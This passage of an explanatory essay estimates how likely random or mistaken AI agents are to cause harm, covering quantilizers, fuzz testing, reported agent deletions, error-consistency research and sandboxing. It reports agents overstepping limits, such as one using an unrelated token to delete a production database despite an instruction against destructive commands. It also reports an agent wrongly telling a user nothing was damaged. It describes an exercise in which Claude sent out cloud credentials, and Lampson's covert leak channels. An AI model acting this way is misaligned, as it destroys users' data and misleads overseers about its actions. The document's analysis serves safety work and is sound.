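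*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* expresses the same view in its title. It also argues that a language model does not know the layout of the machines in a random factory, so if it somehow invented a disastrous plan, the plan "would surely fail to be right in all the details". An agent with tools could look up the details, but only if it were trying to find them. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a character in a dialogue suggests ranking every possible plan for curing cancer by how likely it is to work, and expects most of the promising ones to involve acquiring resources.

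Some people dispute Bensinger's version. In the comments on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, someone reposted AI researcher Richard Ngo's reply to an earlier draft: "I'm worried about agents which try to achieve goals." Another commenter didn't see why deadly plans should be the most common among plans that succeed. Quintin Pope, another researcher, objected that training does not pick at random from all the neural networks that perform well.

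These objections matter because how dangerous a capable AI would be depends on how it chooses among plans that work. A planner that discarded every plan that would hurt people might succeed less often, but the plans it kept would not be deadly. Bensinger and Ngo disagree about whether the danger lies in effective plans or in the agents that pursue them, but neither thinks it comes from chance.

They are also talking about extremely ambitious outcomes. An agent with the right tool can delete a customer database in one step, without a superhuman plan.

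### Keystrokes and tool calls

How likely a random system is to cause harm depends heavily on what counts as one action. Consider a program that types ten characters at random from the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard. The chance that it types a given ten-character command is

$$\frac{1}{95^{10}} \approx 1.7\times 10^{-20}$$

At a million attempts a second, it would need about 1.9 million years on average. Now give the program twenty tools, one of which destroys something, and let it choose among them with equal probability. The chance that it calls the destructive tool at least once in twenty calls is

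$$1-\left(\frac{19}{20}\right)^{20}\approx 64\%$$

Both programs act completely at random. The first must make ten correct choices from 95 options, while the second must make only one from twenty, because the tool's builder has already written the rest of the command.

| Target | Chance per attempt | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| One given tool out of 20 | 1 in 20 | 14 |
| Two given tools in order | 1 in 400 | 277 |
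| Five given tools in order | 1 in 3.2 million | 2.2 million |
| "Bananas" on 30 keys | 1 in 22 billion | 15 billion |
| A given 10-character command | 1 in 6 × 10¹⁹ | 4 × 10¹⁹ |

The table also shows that the harmlessness argument is more convincing for harms that take many specific calls. Even with twenty ready-made tools, a random agent is unlikely to make five specific calls in the right order, and it has practically no chance of making twenty. But within minutes it will cause a harm that takes only one call.

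Even random typing could produce a harmful command if the command is short. Removing one character makes a command 95 times more likely, and at a million attempts a second, a given seven-character command would take a little over two years to appear. On Unix systems, a command of that length can delete a user's entire home folder. No real shell runs commands that fast, but a system that accepted shorter commands would be much easier to damage by accident.

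Many tools also need further input, which brings back some of the protection. A delete tool might require the name of a record, and an agent that has to type a long name one random character at a time will fail on nearly every call. Most of this protection is lost if the agent can pick from a list of existing records, because nearly every call will then work.

### What a language model samples from

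A language model learns from text that people wrote for a purpose, so nearly everything it writes on a command line is a real command. In this respect it is much more like the program with twenty tools than the random typist.

Suppose, as an invented but plausible example, that an agent clearing out old folders names the wrong one once in 1,000 attempts. The resulting command might be the same ten characters as before. The random typist produces that command only once in 6 × 10¹⁹ attempts, even though chance decides the outcome in both cases.

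The twenty-tool example can still be misleading because a language model's probabilities are very uneven. An agent asked to summarize a report may never call a delete tool, while one whose job is deletion will call it constantly.

Long sequences are also more likely from a language model than from a random typist, whose chance of typing the second half of a script doesn't rise after typing the first half by luck. A language model that has written the first half is much more likely to write the second, because the scripts it learned from usually had both. If it starts a cleanup routine in the wrong folder, it may carry out the remaining steps almost automatically.

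So the monkey calculation is a poor guide to a coding agent's mistakes. It still gives good reason to doubt that an agent will carry out an elaborate harmful plan by luck, if nothing in its training or task connects the steps.

### Quantilizers

If optimization is the dangerous part, it might help to use less of it. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a kind of agent that does this, which she named a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives an example, from her abstract, of the behavior quantilizers are meant to avoid: a program that maximizes its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash.

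A maximizer takes the action with the highest score. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as how often a competent person would take it. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the best until their probabilities add up to some fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random. With *q* = 0.01, it draws at random from the best 1% of what people ordinarily do.

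Write γ(*a*) for the probability of action *a* in the base distribution and *Q*(*a*) for its probability under the quantilizer. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total base probability of *q*, so it has to scale them up by 1/*q* to make their probabilities add up to 1. If the cutoff falls in the middle of an action's probability, that action gets only the part above the cutoff. The rest get zero. For every action, then,

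$$Q(a)\le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}$$

Now let *c*(*a*) be the cost of an action, meaning some harm that the score leaves out. Nobody has to know what this cost is, as long as it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution, so with *q* = 0.01 it is at most 100 times as high.

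Suppose people have demonstrated 1,000 actions, all equally likely, and one of them causes a loss of $1 million that the score doesn't count. Choosing at random from all 1,000 loses $1,000 on average. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 chooses at random from the ten best-scoring actions, so its average loss is $100,000 if the bad action is among them and zero otherwise. A maximizer loses the full $1 million if the bad action scores highest, which can easily happen when an action scores well because the score leaves out the loss.

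Taylor also proved, as *When to use quantilization* explains, that a quantilizer achieves the highest score possible when no action may become more than a fixed number of times likelier than it is in the base distribution. At *q* = 1, it imitates the base distribution and gains nothing. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer and the bound stops being useful.

The bound can't make a dangerous base distribution safe. If the base chooses uniformly among twenty tools and one is destructive, it causes harm 5% of the time. The bound for *q* = 0.01 is then 500%, which limits nothing. Random keystrokes are a very safe base, but even the best 1% of random typing is useless. The method needs a base that is both safe and reasonably good at the task, such as a record of what careful people do. Even then, if those people cause a disaster once in 100 actions, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 may cause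 one every time.

The bound also applies only to a single choice, and an agent makes many. Suppose the base distribution has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster with each choice. The quantilizer's chance may be as high as one in 10,000. Over 10,000 separate choices, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1% for the base distribution and may be 63% for the quantilizer.

The problem is worse if a disaster requires several steps. Suppose it takes ten, and the base distribution gives each one a 1% chance when its turn comes. The whole sequence then has a chance of 10⁻²⁰, about the same as the ten-character command. But if each step scores best when its turn comes, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 takes all ten with certainty. Each step becomes 100 times more likely, so the whole sequence becomes 10²⁰ times more likely.

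Long harmful sequences are improbable when every step is random, but a modest preference at each step can be enough to make one certain, so their length alone doesn't make them safe to ignore. A quantilizer can avoid this by choosing once among complete ten-step plans, so that the factor of 100 applies to the whole plan and the chance stays below 10⁻¹⁸. It would then need a base distribution over complete plans and a way to score them, and it could not freely change the plan halfway through.

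### Self-replicators from random programs

Chance can also produce programs that look purposeful. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated "soup" of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. The programs run in an extended version of Brainfuck, a minimal programming language. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and two of those copy a byte from one place to another. A program and its data share the same memory, so the program can overwrite itself.

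In each round, the simulation paired the programs at random, joined each pair end to end and ran the result for a limited number of steps. It then split each pair and returned both halves to the soup with whatever changes they had made to each other. Random mutation also altered some bytes, at a rate of 0.024%. Nobody gave the programs a goal or rewarded any of them.

In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-replicating programs took over the soup within about 16,000 rounds. The researchers detected this by measuring how well the soup compressed, since many copies of one program compress much better than noise. To test whether the replicators had been there from the start, they ran 1,000 soups for only 128 rounds, and replicators took over in three. When they planted a handwritten replicator, it took over within 128 rounds in 22% of runs. Without mutation, and with a fixed sequence of pairings, about half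 of the long runs still ended in a takeover. They concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and each other.

Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) revised this explanation in *BFF*, a follow-up from the same Google team. They built a test that detects replicators directly. It runs a program next to random noise for five generations on several separate tapes and checks whether at least 48 of the program's 64 bytes are preserved. When they tested random strings that had never interacted with anything, about one in 29 million was a replicator. The soup produced its first replicator after about 5 million programs had been tested, so it was only about six times faster than drawing strings at random.

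Random sampling found replicators faster than the soup did when half the bytes, on average, were instructions or the number 64, which helps a program line up its copy with its neighbor. About one string in 94,000 was then a replicator. Knierim and colleagues concluded that interaction isn't an unusually good way to find replicators, although replicators need it to spread. John Koza had earlier noticed that random search could also find self-replicating programs in Lisp, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025).

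One in 29 million is remarkably high, given that a search for one particular string among the roughly 10¹⁵⁴ possible strings of 64 bytes would be hopeless. At that rate, about 5 × 10¹⁴⁶ of the strings are replicators. There are so many because a short copying loop is enough and most of the other bytes can be anything.

Replicators don't arise by chance when they have to be long. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, in which the shortest replicator they could write took 60 bytes. None appeared, even after billions of executions, and none appeared in a variant that allowed a 25-byte replicator. When the researchers planted a replicator in either language, it often took over. In a version of Forth where a single byte could copy itself, replicators took over nearly every soup within 1,000 rounds.

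Chance can produce the first working copier in the soup, but the takeover happens because the copier then copies itself. *Counting arguments and AI* makes a similar point about biology: evolution is not random, even though mutation is, because changes that help an organism reproduce tend to persist. This fits the view that large effects come from optimization. It also shows that optimization can begin without anyone setting a goal, so we can't assume that a system without a goal will remain aimless.

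The experiment is much weaker evidence of how likely an AI agent is to cause harm. The programs ran in a closed simulation where they could damage only each other, and a self-replicator isn't harmful just because it copies itself. A long run included about a billion paired executions, each of which could rewrite the programs in the pair. A deployed language model doesn't normally change its own weights when it runs a command, and most of its tool calls don't produce copies of themselves.

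The closest parallel would be a group of agents that write notes or code for other agents to read and run. Text that led its readers to copy it could spread through the group even if it first appeared by accident. How likely this is depends on how short such a text could be and how many versions of it would work, and we can't infer either for language models from the Brainfuck numbers.

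## What random and mistaken actions have done in practice

Evidence from real systems gives some idea of which values of *p*, the chance of harm per action, are realistic. Programmers have been sending random input to ordinary software since the 1980s, and there are some detailed accounts of AI agents deleting data by mistake.

### Fuzz testing

Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, started testing Unix programs with random input after a storm. According to Reid's reading note on the resulting paper, *An empirical study of the reliability of UNIX utilities*, one of the paper's authors was connected to his workstation over a dial-up phone line, and rain kept adding stray characters to what he typed. He expected the noise but was surprised that it crashed the programs he was using.

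Miller set the experiment as a class project in the autumn of 1988. The 1990 paper, *An empirical study of the reliability of UNIX utilities*, describes a generator of random characters called fuzz, a program called ptyjig that passed them to interactive utilities, and scripts that automated the tests. A utility failed if it crashed or hung (looped endlessly). Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of Operating System Utilities*, tested almost 90 utilities on each of six versions of Unix, one of which had already gone through commercial product testing.

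Programmers now call this method fuzz testing, and Miller has repeated it several times. *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Wilson, 2021) gives the results of the 2020 repetition. An earlier study from the same group, *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of MacOS Applications Using Random Testing*, also covered programs with windows and menus.

| System | Programs tested | Share that failed |
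|---|---|---|
| Six versions of Unix, 1989 | Almost 90 on each | 24–33% |
| Mac OS X, command line | 135 | 7% |
| Mac OS X, graphical | 30 | 73% |
| Linux, 2020 | 74 | 12% |
| FreeBSD, 2020 | 78 | 19% |
| macOS, 2020 | 76 | 16% |

The causes in 2020 were the same as thirty years earlier, according to Wilson. Programs misused pointers (stored memory addresses), went past the ends of arrays, or failed to check whether a request to the operating system had worked.

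These figures give the share of programs that failed, not the chance of failure per input. Suppose a tester sends 100 random inputs to each of 100 programs, and 12 of the programs crash at least once. The table would show 12%, but the chance of a crash per input would be 0.12% if each of the 12 crashed on only one input, and 12% if they crashed on every input.

Crashes also rarely do serious harm. When a text-sorting utility crashes, the user loses a few seconds and runs it again. Some of the underlying faults are more dangerous, because an attacker can sometimes use an array error to take over a program. Random input is good at finding such faults, but taking over the program nearly always requires deliberately designed input. This fits the view that aimless action is mostly harmless, but one in four programs failed, which is hard to square with the stronger claim that aimless action does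 nothing.

### The Android tester and Chaos Monkey

Fuzz testing mostly sends random input to programs that can do little damage, but other random testers have controlled real phones and servers. Android has a tool called the Monkey, like the one on the Macintosh, which runs on a real or simulated phone. It generates pseudo-random events and sends them to the system, according to AppSec Labs' *Android emu tricks*.

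A phone in the lab where Google ran these tests once called 911, according to an engineer named Bruce in Chet Haase's book *Androids*. Bruce, who expanded the lab from seven devices to more than 400, recalls walking in one day and hearing a voice ask, "What's your emergency?" The passage is quoted in a Hacker News discussion, under a comment by lawgimenez.

The Android team responded with the function isUserAMonkey, which lets an app check whether a tester is operating it. According to a comment in the e Foundation's copy of the Android code, apps can use this to avoid actions such as "calling 911 or posting on public forums". The check has the same weakness as the MonkeyLives flag on the Macintosh, because an app without it will place the call anyway. A failure is more serious here because a false emergency call takes up the time of someone outside the company.

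The 911 call is unsurprising, because the harmful sequence is short and many copies were running. On an empty dial pad with ten digits and a call button, four random taps call 911 on average once in 14,641 tries. If 400 phones each made one such try a day, the lab would call 911 about once every 37 days.

Netflix built Chaos Monkey, a testing program that deliberately switches off randomly chosen servers while customers are using them. IEEE Computer Society's *Netflix chaos engineering*, written by the company's engineers, describes how Netflix created it after moving from its own data center to rented cloud servers, which were more likely to disappear without warning. Netflix could not force its engineers to design for such failures, according to a company statement in OStatic's *Netflix Upgrades its Powerful "Chaos Monkey" Open Cloud Utility*. Making the failures frequent gave the engineers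 a reason to do so.

Netflix put tight limits on when and where Chaos Monkey could act. It ran from 9am to 3pm on weekdays, when engineers were at work and could fix what broke. According to ITPro's *Netflix lets Chaos Monkey run riot on AWS virtual machines*, it switched off only machines in Auto Scaling Groups, which are sets of servers that should automatically replace any that are lost. LinuxInsider adds that users could adjust the probability of a shutdown, and that even the highest setting allowed one per group per day. Application owners could opt out, but Netflix included everyone by default.

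A company with 100 groups on the highest setting would therefore lose 100 servers every working day. Most of these shutdowns should do no lasting harm, because an identical server takes over. The chance that a shutdown does harm depends mainly on what the server held, and a single one could be disastrous if that server had the only copy of a database.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers relied on. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The database was on servers run by Railway, a cloud hosting company. About 30 hours later, PocketOS's founder, Crane, published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

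The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of a system where developers try out changes. It found mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a unit of storage. The deletion required a token, a string of characters that authorizes requests to Railway, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task.

Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and says he did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent used the token to send Railway a single request containing the delete command and the volume's identifier. Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, carried out the request immediately, without requiring confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

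The volume also contained its own backups, so these were lost too, and the newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday, the next day, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars that no longer appeared in the rental records. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway later recovered the data, and Crane announced the recovery in a message of 27 April, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab's post on Railway's company blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete the volume, and that nobody had told the agent to delete a database.

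Crane, writing before the recovery, believed the backups had been lost with the volume, but Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, even for customers who haven't set up their own. The agent's request had triggered further deletions in Railway's records, which made the backups look unavailable.

Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with limited access. Crane says that every Railway token has full power over an account and that users had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says that tokens limited to one workspace or one project already existed, and that PocketOS had one with the widest access. He concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make clear which kind to choose.

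Crane complained that the API allowed instant deletion. In sungkhum's Railway forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, someone pointed out that the company had offered grace periods for deleted volumes before the incident. According to Abdelwahab's post, both can be right, because a person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, while the same command sent by a program through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

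Why the agent made the deletion is less certain. When Crane asked it to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. It also quoted an instruction against destructive commands that it had not followed. A language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it describes what led to the action, so the reply may not be the confession Crane calls it. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement about the incident from Cursor or Anthropic.

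A program typing at random would almost certainly never have sent that request. The first eight characters of the volume's identifier have about 4.3 billion possible values, and the token must have been much harder to guess. The agent did not have to guess either, because it could search files and look things up. It started with a bad idea about how to fix the credentials, and each later step followed sensibly from the one before.

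### Other deletions

CNews' *ИИ Claude уничтожил 116 ГБ проектов программиста, который попросил почистить временные файлы* (2026) describes an October 2026 GitHub report in which a Windows user said Anthropic's Claude Code had deleted 116 GB of his files. He had asked it to analyze a machine learning competition. Claude Code started several helper agents, one of which tried to delete the temporary files left over from the analysis. It deleted personal files and projects instead because of an error in its command.

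The deletion ran for about 50 minutes. The user tried to stop it, and a message said the task had stopped, but files kept disappearing. The agent then checked that the main folders, such as Documents and Downloads, still existed and concluded that nothing was damaged. The folders were empty. The user recovered some projects from copies on GitHub and lost most of the rest. The only source for these events is the user's own account.

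William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers in some old lecture notes. He returned from lunch to a message saying that it had accidentally deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he recovered the files through Dropbox, an online storage service. This case also relies on the user's own description of events, although the report quotes the agent's messages.

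It is sometimes unclear whether an agent was responsible. The Swedish version of the television competition *The Challenge* lost its finished edit a few weeks before it was due to air. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The backup system also failed. The raw footage survived, but the producers have to edit the season again, and Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* says the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027.

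Whether people recovered their data depended mostly on whether a copy existed somewhere the deletion could not reach. Baude's files were in Dropbox, and the PocketOS database was in Railway's off-site backups. The Windows user had copies of only some projects. Under the definition used earlier, the PocketOS deletion was reversible, although Crane had to treat it as irreversible for about three days.

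### Scattered errors and consistent ones

One deletion can't show whether the agent would do the same thing again. If it would, testers could find the problem by repeating the task once or twice, but if the outcome varies from run to run, a clean test is much weaker evidence that the agent is safe. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the error in language models is consistent and how much varies between runs. They wanted to know whether advanced AI systems would fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by being "a hot mess", acting in ways that serve no goal.

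They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Hägele and colleagues call the share of a model's error that comes from variance its "error-incoherence". A model that always picks the same wrong answer scores 0, while one whose errors are entirely inconsistent scores 1.

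The arithmetic is simple for coding tasks, where they checked which automatic tests the model's code passed. Take a single test that the code passes in a share *r* of attempts, and count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The average result misses the target of 1 by 1 − *r*, so

$$\underbrace{1-r}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{(1-r)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{r(1-r)}_{\text{variance}}$$

Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals *r*, the fraction of attempts in which the code passes the test. If the code passes nine times in ten, the error is 0.1 and the error-incoherence is 0.9. If it never passes, the error-incoherence is zero.

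Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, real programming problems, and questions about how a model would behave in safety-related situations. On all of these tasks, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

Longer tasks tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same task. They split the attempts at each science question at the median reasoning length, and the attempts at each programming problem at the median number of actions. Average scores were similar in both halves, but the errors in the longer half were considerably more incoherent.

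The effect of model size varied more. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the researchers describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

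Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper concludes that AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Several critics think the experiments can't support this. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argues that the technical meaning of incoherence is far from the ordinary one, and that no outcome of the experiments would have justified conclusions about future AI. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* objects that something unrelated to the models could have produced the same results. According to *From drift to hot mess failures*, the "Hot Mess" paper's author has since suggested a narrower name, roughly "cross-sample error-consistency".

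The formula for a single test supports RobertM's first complaint. The agent in the earlier example, which names the wrong folder once in 1,000 attempts, has an error-incoherence of 99.9% when scored like a coding test. An agent that deliberately sabotaged one attempt in 1,000 would get the same score. Any rare failure looks incoherent on this measure, so the score can't show whether the failure was deliberate.

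The findings are more useful for the narrower question of whether trying again would help. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged. They point out that this is impractical for actions in the world, because an agent usually can't return to the earlier state and try again.

An agent can, however, write a command several times before running it. If each draft independently has a 1% chance of naming the wrong folder, at least two of three drafts will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Redrafting would not prevent errors caused by misreading the request.

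### Why incident reports do not give a rate

The chance of harm per action can be estimated by dividing the number of harmful actions by the total number of actions. Incident reports provide only a rough estimate of the number of harmful actions and no information about the total.

The largest count so far is in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* by Cyera, a company that sells data security products. According to РИАМО's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, Cyera examined 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, 344 of which concerned companies. It found real damage in 137 cases, 65 of which involved deleted data. In one case where the damage did not come from lost data, an internal agent at Amazon's cloud business disabled part of a working system, and a service was down for about 13 hours.

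We can't tell from the 65 reported deletions how often an AI agent's action leads to one, because nobody has published a count of the harmless actions. If all 65 happened as reported and there were no others, the rate would be about one in 15 million if agents took a billion actions in that period, or one in 15 billion if they took a trillion.

The number of deletions is uncertain too. Companies have reason to keep quiet about their losses, and a user who restores a folder from a backup may never mention it. But one dramatic incident can produce several reports. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists three reports for PocketOS alone. Some reports, possibly including the one on the Swedish case, may also be wrong about the cause.

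The reports can still show that something is possible and how it happened. Deletion accounts for 65 of the 137 cases, but this doesn't mean it makes up 47% of the damage agents do, because a missing database is much easier to notice than a wrong figure in a spreadsheet.

### The measured share of irreversible actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers who ran its models in their own software in late 2025 and early 2026. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the calls, so they had Claude classify each one from its context. Of the sampled calls, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

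That is about 8,000 calls in the sample. They are probably concentrated in certain jobs, such as customer service, since Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. If every call instead had the same independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that made 100 calls would have about a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action.

Most irreversible actions are what the user wanted. The study did not measure how many were mistakes, so we can't work out the chance of harm from the 0.8% figure alone. As an invented example, if one in 1,000 irreversible actions were a harmful mistake, the chance of irreversible harm would be eight in a million per call. A company whose agents made 100,000 calls would have about a 55% chance of at least one such mistake. These estimates leave out reversible harms such as the 13-hour outage.

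Anthropic could not tell whether the actions it classified were real or simulated, and it looked at calls one at a time, so it would miss harm that builds up over several steps. Its sample included only its own models, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Mistaken calls may also be especially hard to classify. If an agent believes it is deleting a spare test volume, the surrounding text will make the deletion look harmless.

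The 0.8% share of irreversible actions may be low partly because of safeguards. According to Anthropic, about 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard, such as limited permissions or human approval, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. The true share involving a person was probably lower, because Claude tended to report human involvement where there was none.

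An operator can do better by logging every call its own agent makes and checking for harm. This takes a surprisingly long record. If *n* independent calls have all been harmless, the highest value of *p* that is still reasonably consistent with the record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one for which

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 harmless calls, the operator can rule out a chance of harm per call above about one in 3,300. Ruling out a chance above one in a million takes about three million harmless calls, all under the same conditions. A new model, a new tool or a forgotten token in a file can change those conditions, which makes the old record weak evidence about the next call.

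## How sandboxing limits what an action can affect

Some engineers try to make the environment safe for any action an agent might take, so that nobody has to predict its actions or estimate the chance of harm from its record. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. A sandbox limits the damage. Anthropic thinks training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood of failure, while the possible damage grows as people give agents more access.

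*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating the language model the way an operating system treats an untrusted user. An operating system stops one user from deleting another's files, whether the attempt comes from malice, confusion or random keystrokes.

In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions but also told it to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions came from the user, so the model's built-in defenses had nothing unusual to detect. A sandbox that blocked either the file or the address would have prevented all 24 leaks.

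### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson described a version of this problem in which a customer runs someone else's program on private data. He thought programmers already knew well enough how to stop such a program from reading or changing the customer's other files. The confinement problem is to stop the program from passing the data it was given to the program's owner.

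Lampson listed seven ways a confined program could leak data to its owner. It could keep the data until its owner next called it, write the data to a permanent file, put it in a temporary file that the owner can read, or send a message. It could also encode a few bits in the bill for its services. The other two ways are harder to notice. If the system doesn't let two programs open a file at once, the confined program can open and close a file while another program tests whether it is available, and each test reveals one bit. The confined program can also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use while another program measures how the machine speeds up and slows down.

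Under Lampson's simplest rule, total isolation, a confined program cannot call any other program. This works if the program also keeps no memory between runs, but he considered it impractical. His alternative, transitivity, lets the program call others as long as any untrusted program it calls is also confined. Information can also leak through paths such as the bill and the machine's load. The customer has to decide what the program can put into these paths, and the operating system may have to slow the program down to enforce that decision.

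Lampson used the term "covert channels" for paths that nobody designed to carry information, such as the machine's load. Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that closing them would reduce performance unreasonably, according to lecture slides from Purdue University. Lampson had already suggested the less demanding option of limiting how much information they could carry.

Covert channels matter little for an agent that acts at random, because sender and receiver need a shared code and random changes in a machine's load carry no message. Ordinary channels matter more, because an agent with network access can post a private file to a public site in one call. Lampson was concerned with leaks, but the deletions described earlier were damage, and preventing damage mostly means controlling what a program can write.

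### One command, step by step

Suppose the agent clearing temporary files in the earlier example runs the project's own cleanup script, and a mistake in the script makes it delete the user's home folder. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes how Claude Code handles shell commands when its sandbox is on.

Claude Code first compares the text of the command with its permission rules. In auto-allow mode, most commands that can run inside the sandbox need no approval. The text here only names a script, so it doesn't show the deletion, and the command starts.

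The operating system enforces the next limits, using a built-in feature called Seatbelt on macOS and a tool called bubblewrap on Linux. To open or delete a file, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. By default, the sandbox lets a command read nearly every file on the computer but write only to the working directory and the folders inside it. Deleting a file counts as writing, so the script gets an error for each file it tries to delete elsewhere in the home folder. If the project is in the home folder, though, the script can still delete the project.

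The script's network traffic has to go through a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy compares the requested hostname with a list of allowed domains. The list starts empty, and Claude Code prompts the user the first time a command needs a new domain.

Under Lampson's transitivity rule, any program that the script starts inherits the same limits, as do the programs that those programs start. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains why the operating system has to enforce this rule. An application can inspect a tool call before running it, but can't monitor or control what the resulting program does. For example, the cleanup script's name doesn't show what the script deletes.

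Inside the sandbox, a forbidden deletion fails regardless of why the model attempted it. The model then receives the error and may try something else. Claude Code lets it retry a failed command outside the sandbox if the user approves, and an administrator can turn this option off.

OpenAI's Codex has similar defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs commands with the network off and lets them write only to the current workspace. Within the workspace, the folders that hold the project's version history and Codex's own settings are read-only.

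Some limits depend on details known only when the program runs, such as the address it tries to contact. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, describe a Linux sandbox in which the kernel enforces fixed rules and a supervising process makes these other decisions. Part of the program could change the address in memory after the supervisor approves it but before the kernel uses it, so Sandlock copies the address once, checks the copy and uses that copy to make the connection. Wang and Zheng tested ten operations, some allowed and some forbidden, and all ten had the result the rules required.

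### Processes, containers and virtual machines

Claude Code's sandbox and Sandlock apply restrictions at the process level. The command runs as an ordinary program on the user's computer (the host), with rules about what it can access. A container gives programs their own file system and their own view of the network and other processes, but they still use the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs under a hypervisor, software that divides one physical computer into several simulated ones.

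| Method | What it shares with the host | Approximate start-up time | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | Kernel and any files the rules allow | 6 ms (Sandlock), 30 ms (bubblewrap) | Kernel flaws, readable files, writable folders |
| Container | Kernel and any shared folders | 300 ms (Docker) | Kernel flaws, shared folders |
| Container with an extra kernel layer | Shared folders, with less direct use of the host kernel | 200 ms (gVisor) | Flaws in the extra layer, shared folders |
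| Small virtual machine | Physical hardware and any shared folders | 100 ms (Firecracker) | Hypervisor flaws, shared folders |

The times come from Wang and Zheng, Sandlock's developers, who benchmarked only Sandlock and Docker themselves. On their workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a trivial command, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock overall. Other setups may give different results.

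If an agent ran 1,000 short commands and started a new sandbox for each, startup would take five minutes with containers, at 300 milliseconds each, or six seconds with Sandlock. Using one container for the whole session nearly eliminates the difference, but a command can then damage files that an earlier command left there.

Sandlock slows a running program very little. Redis, a widely used database, handled 75,200 write requests a second inside Sandlock and 75,500 without it, while Redis in Docker reached about 76% of the unrestricted speed. The slowdown was larger for small network messages that Sandlock's supervisor had to check, with a round trip taking 55 microseconds instead of 20. That delay hardly matters for an agent that waits seconds for a language model to reply.

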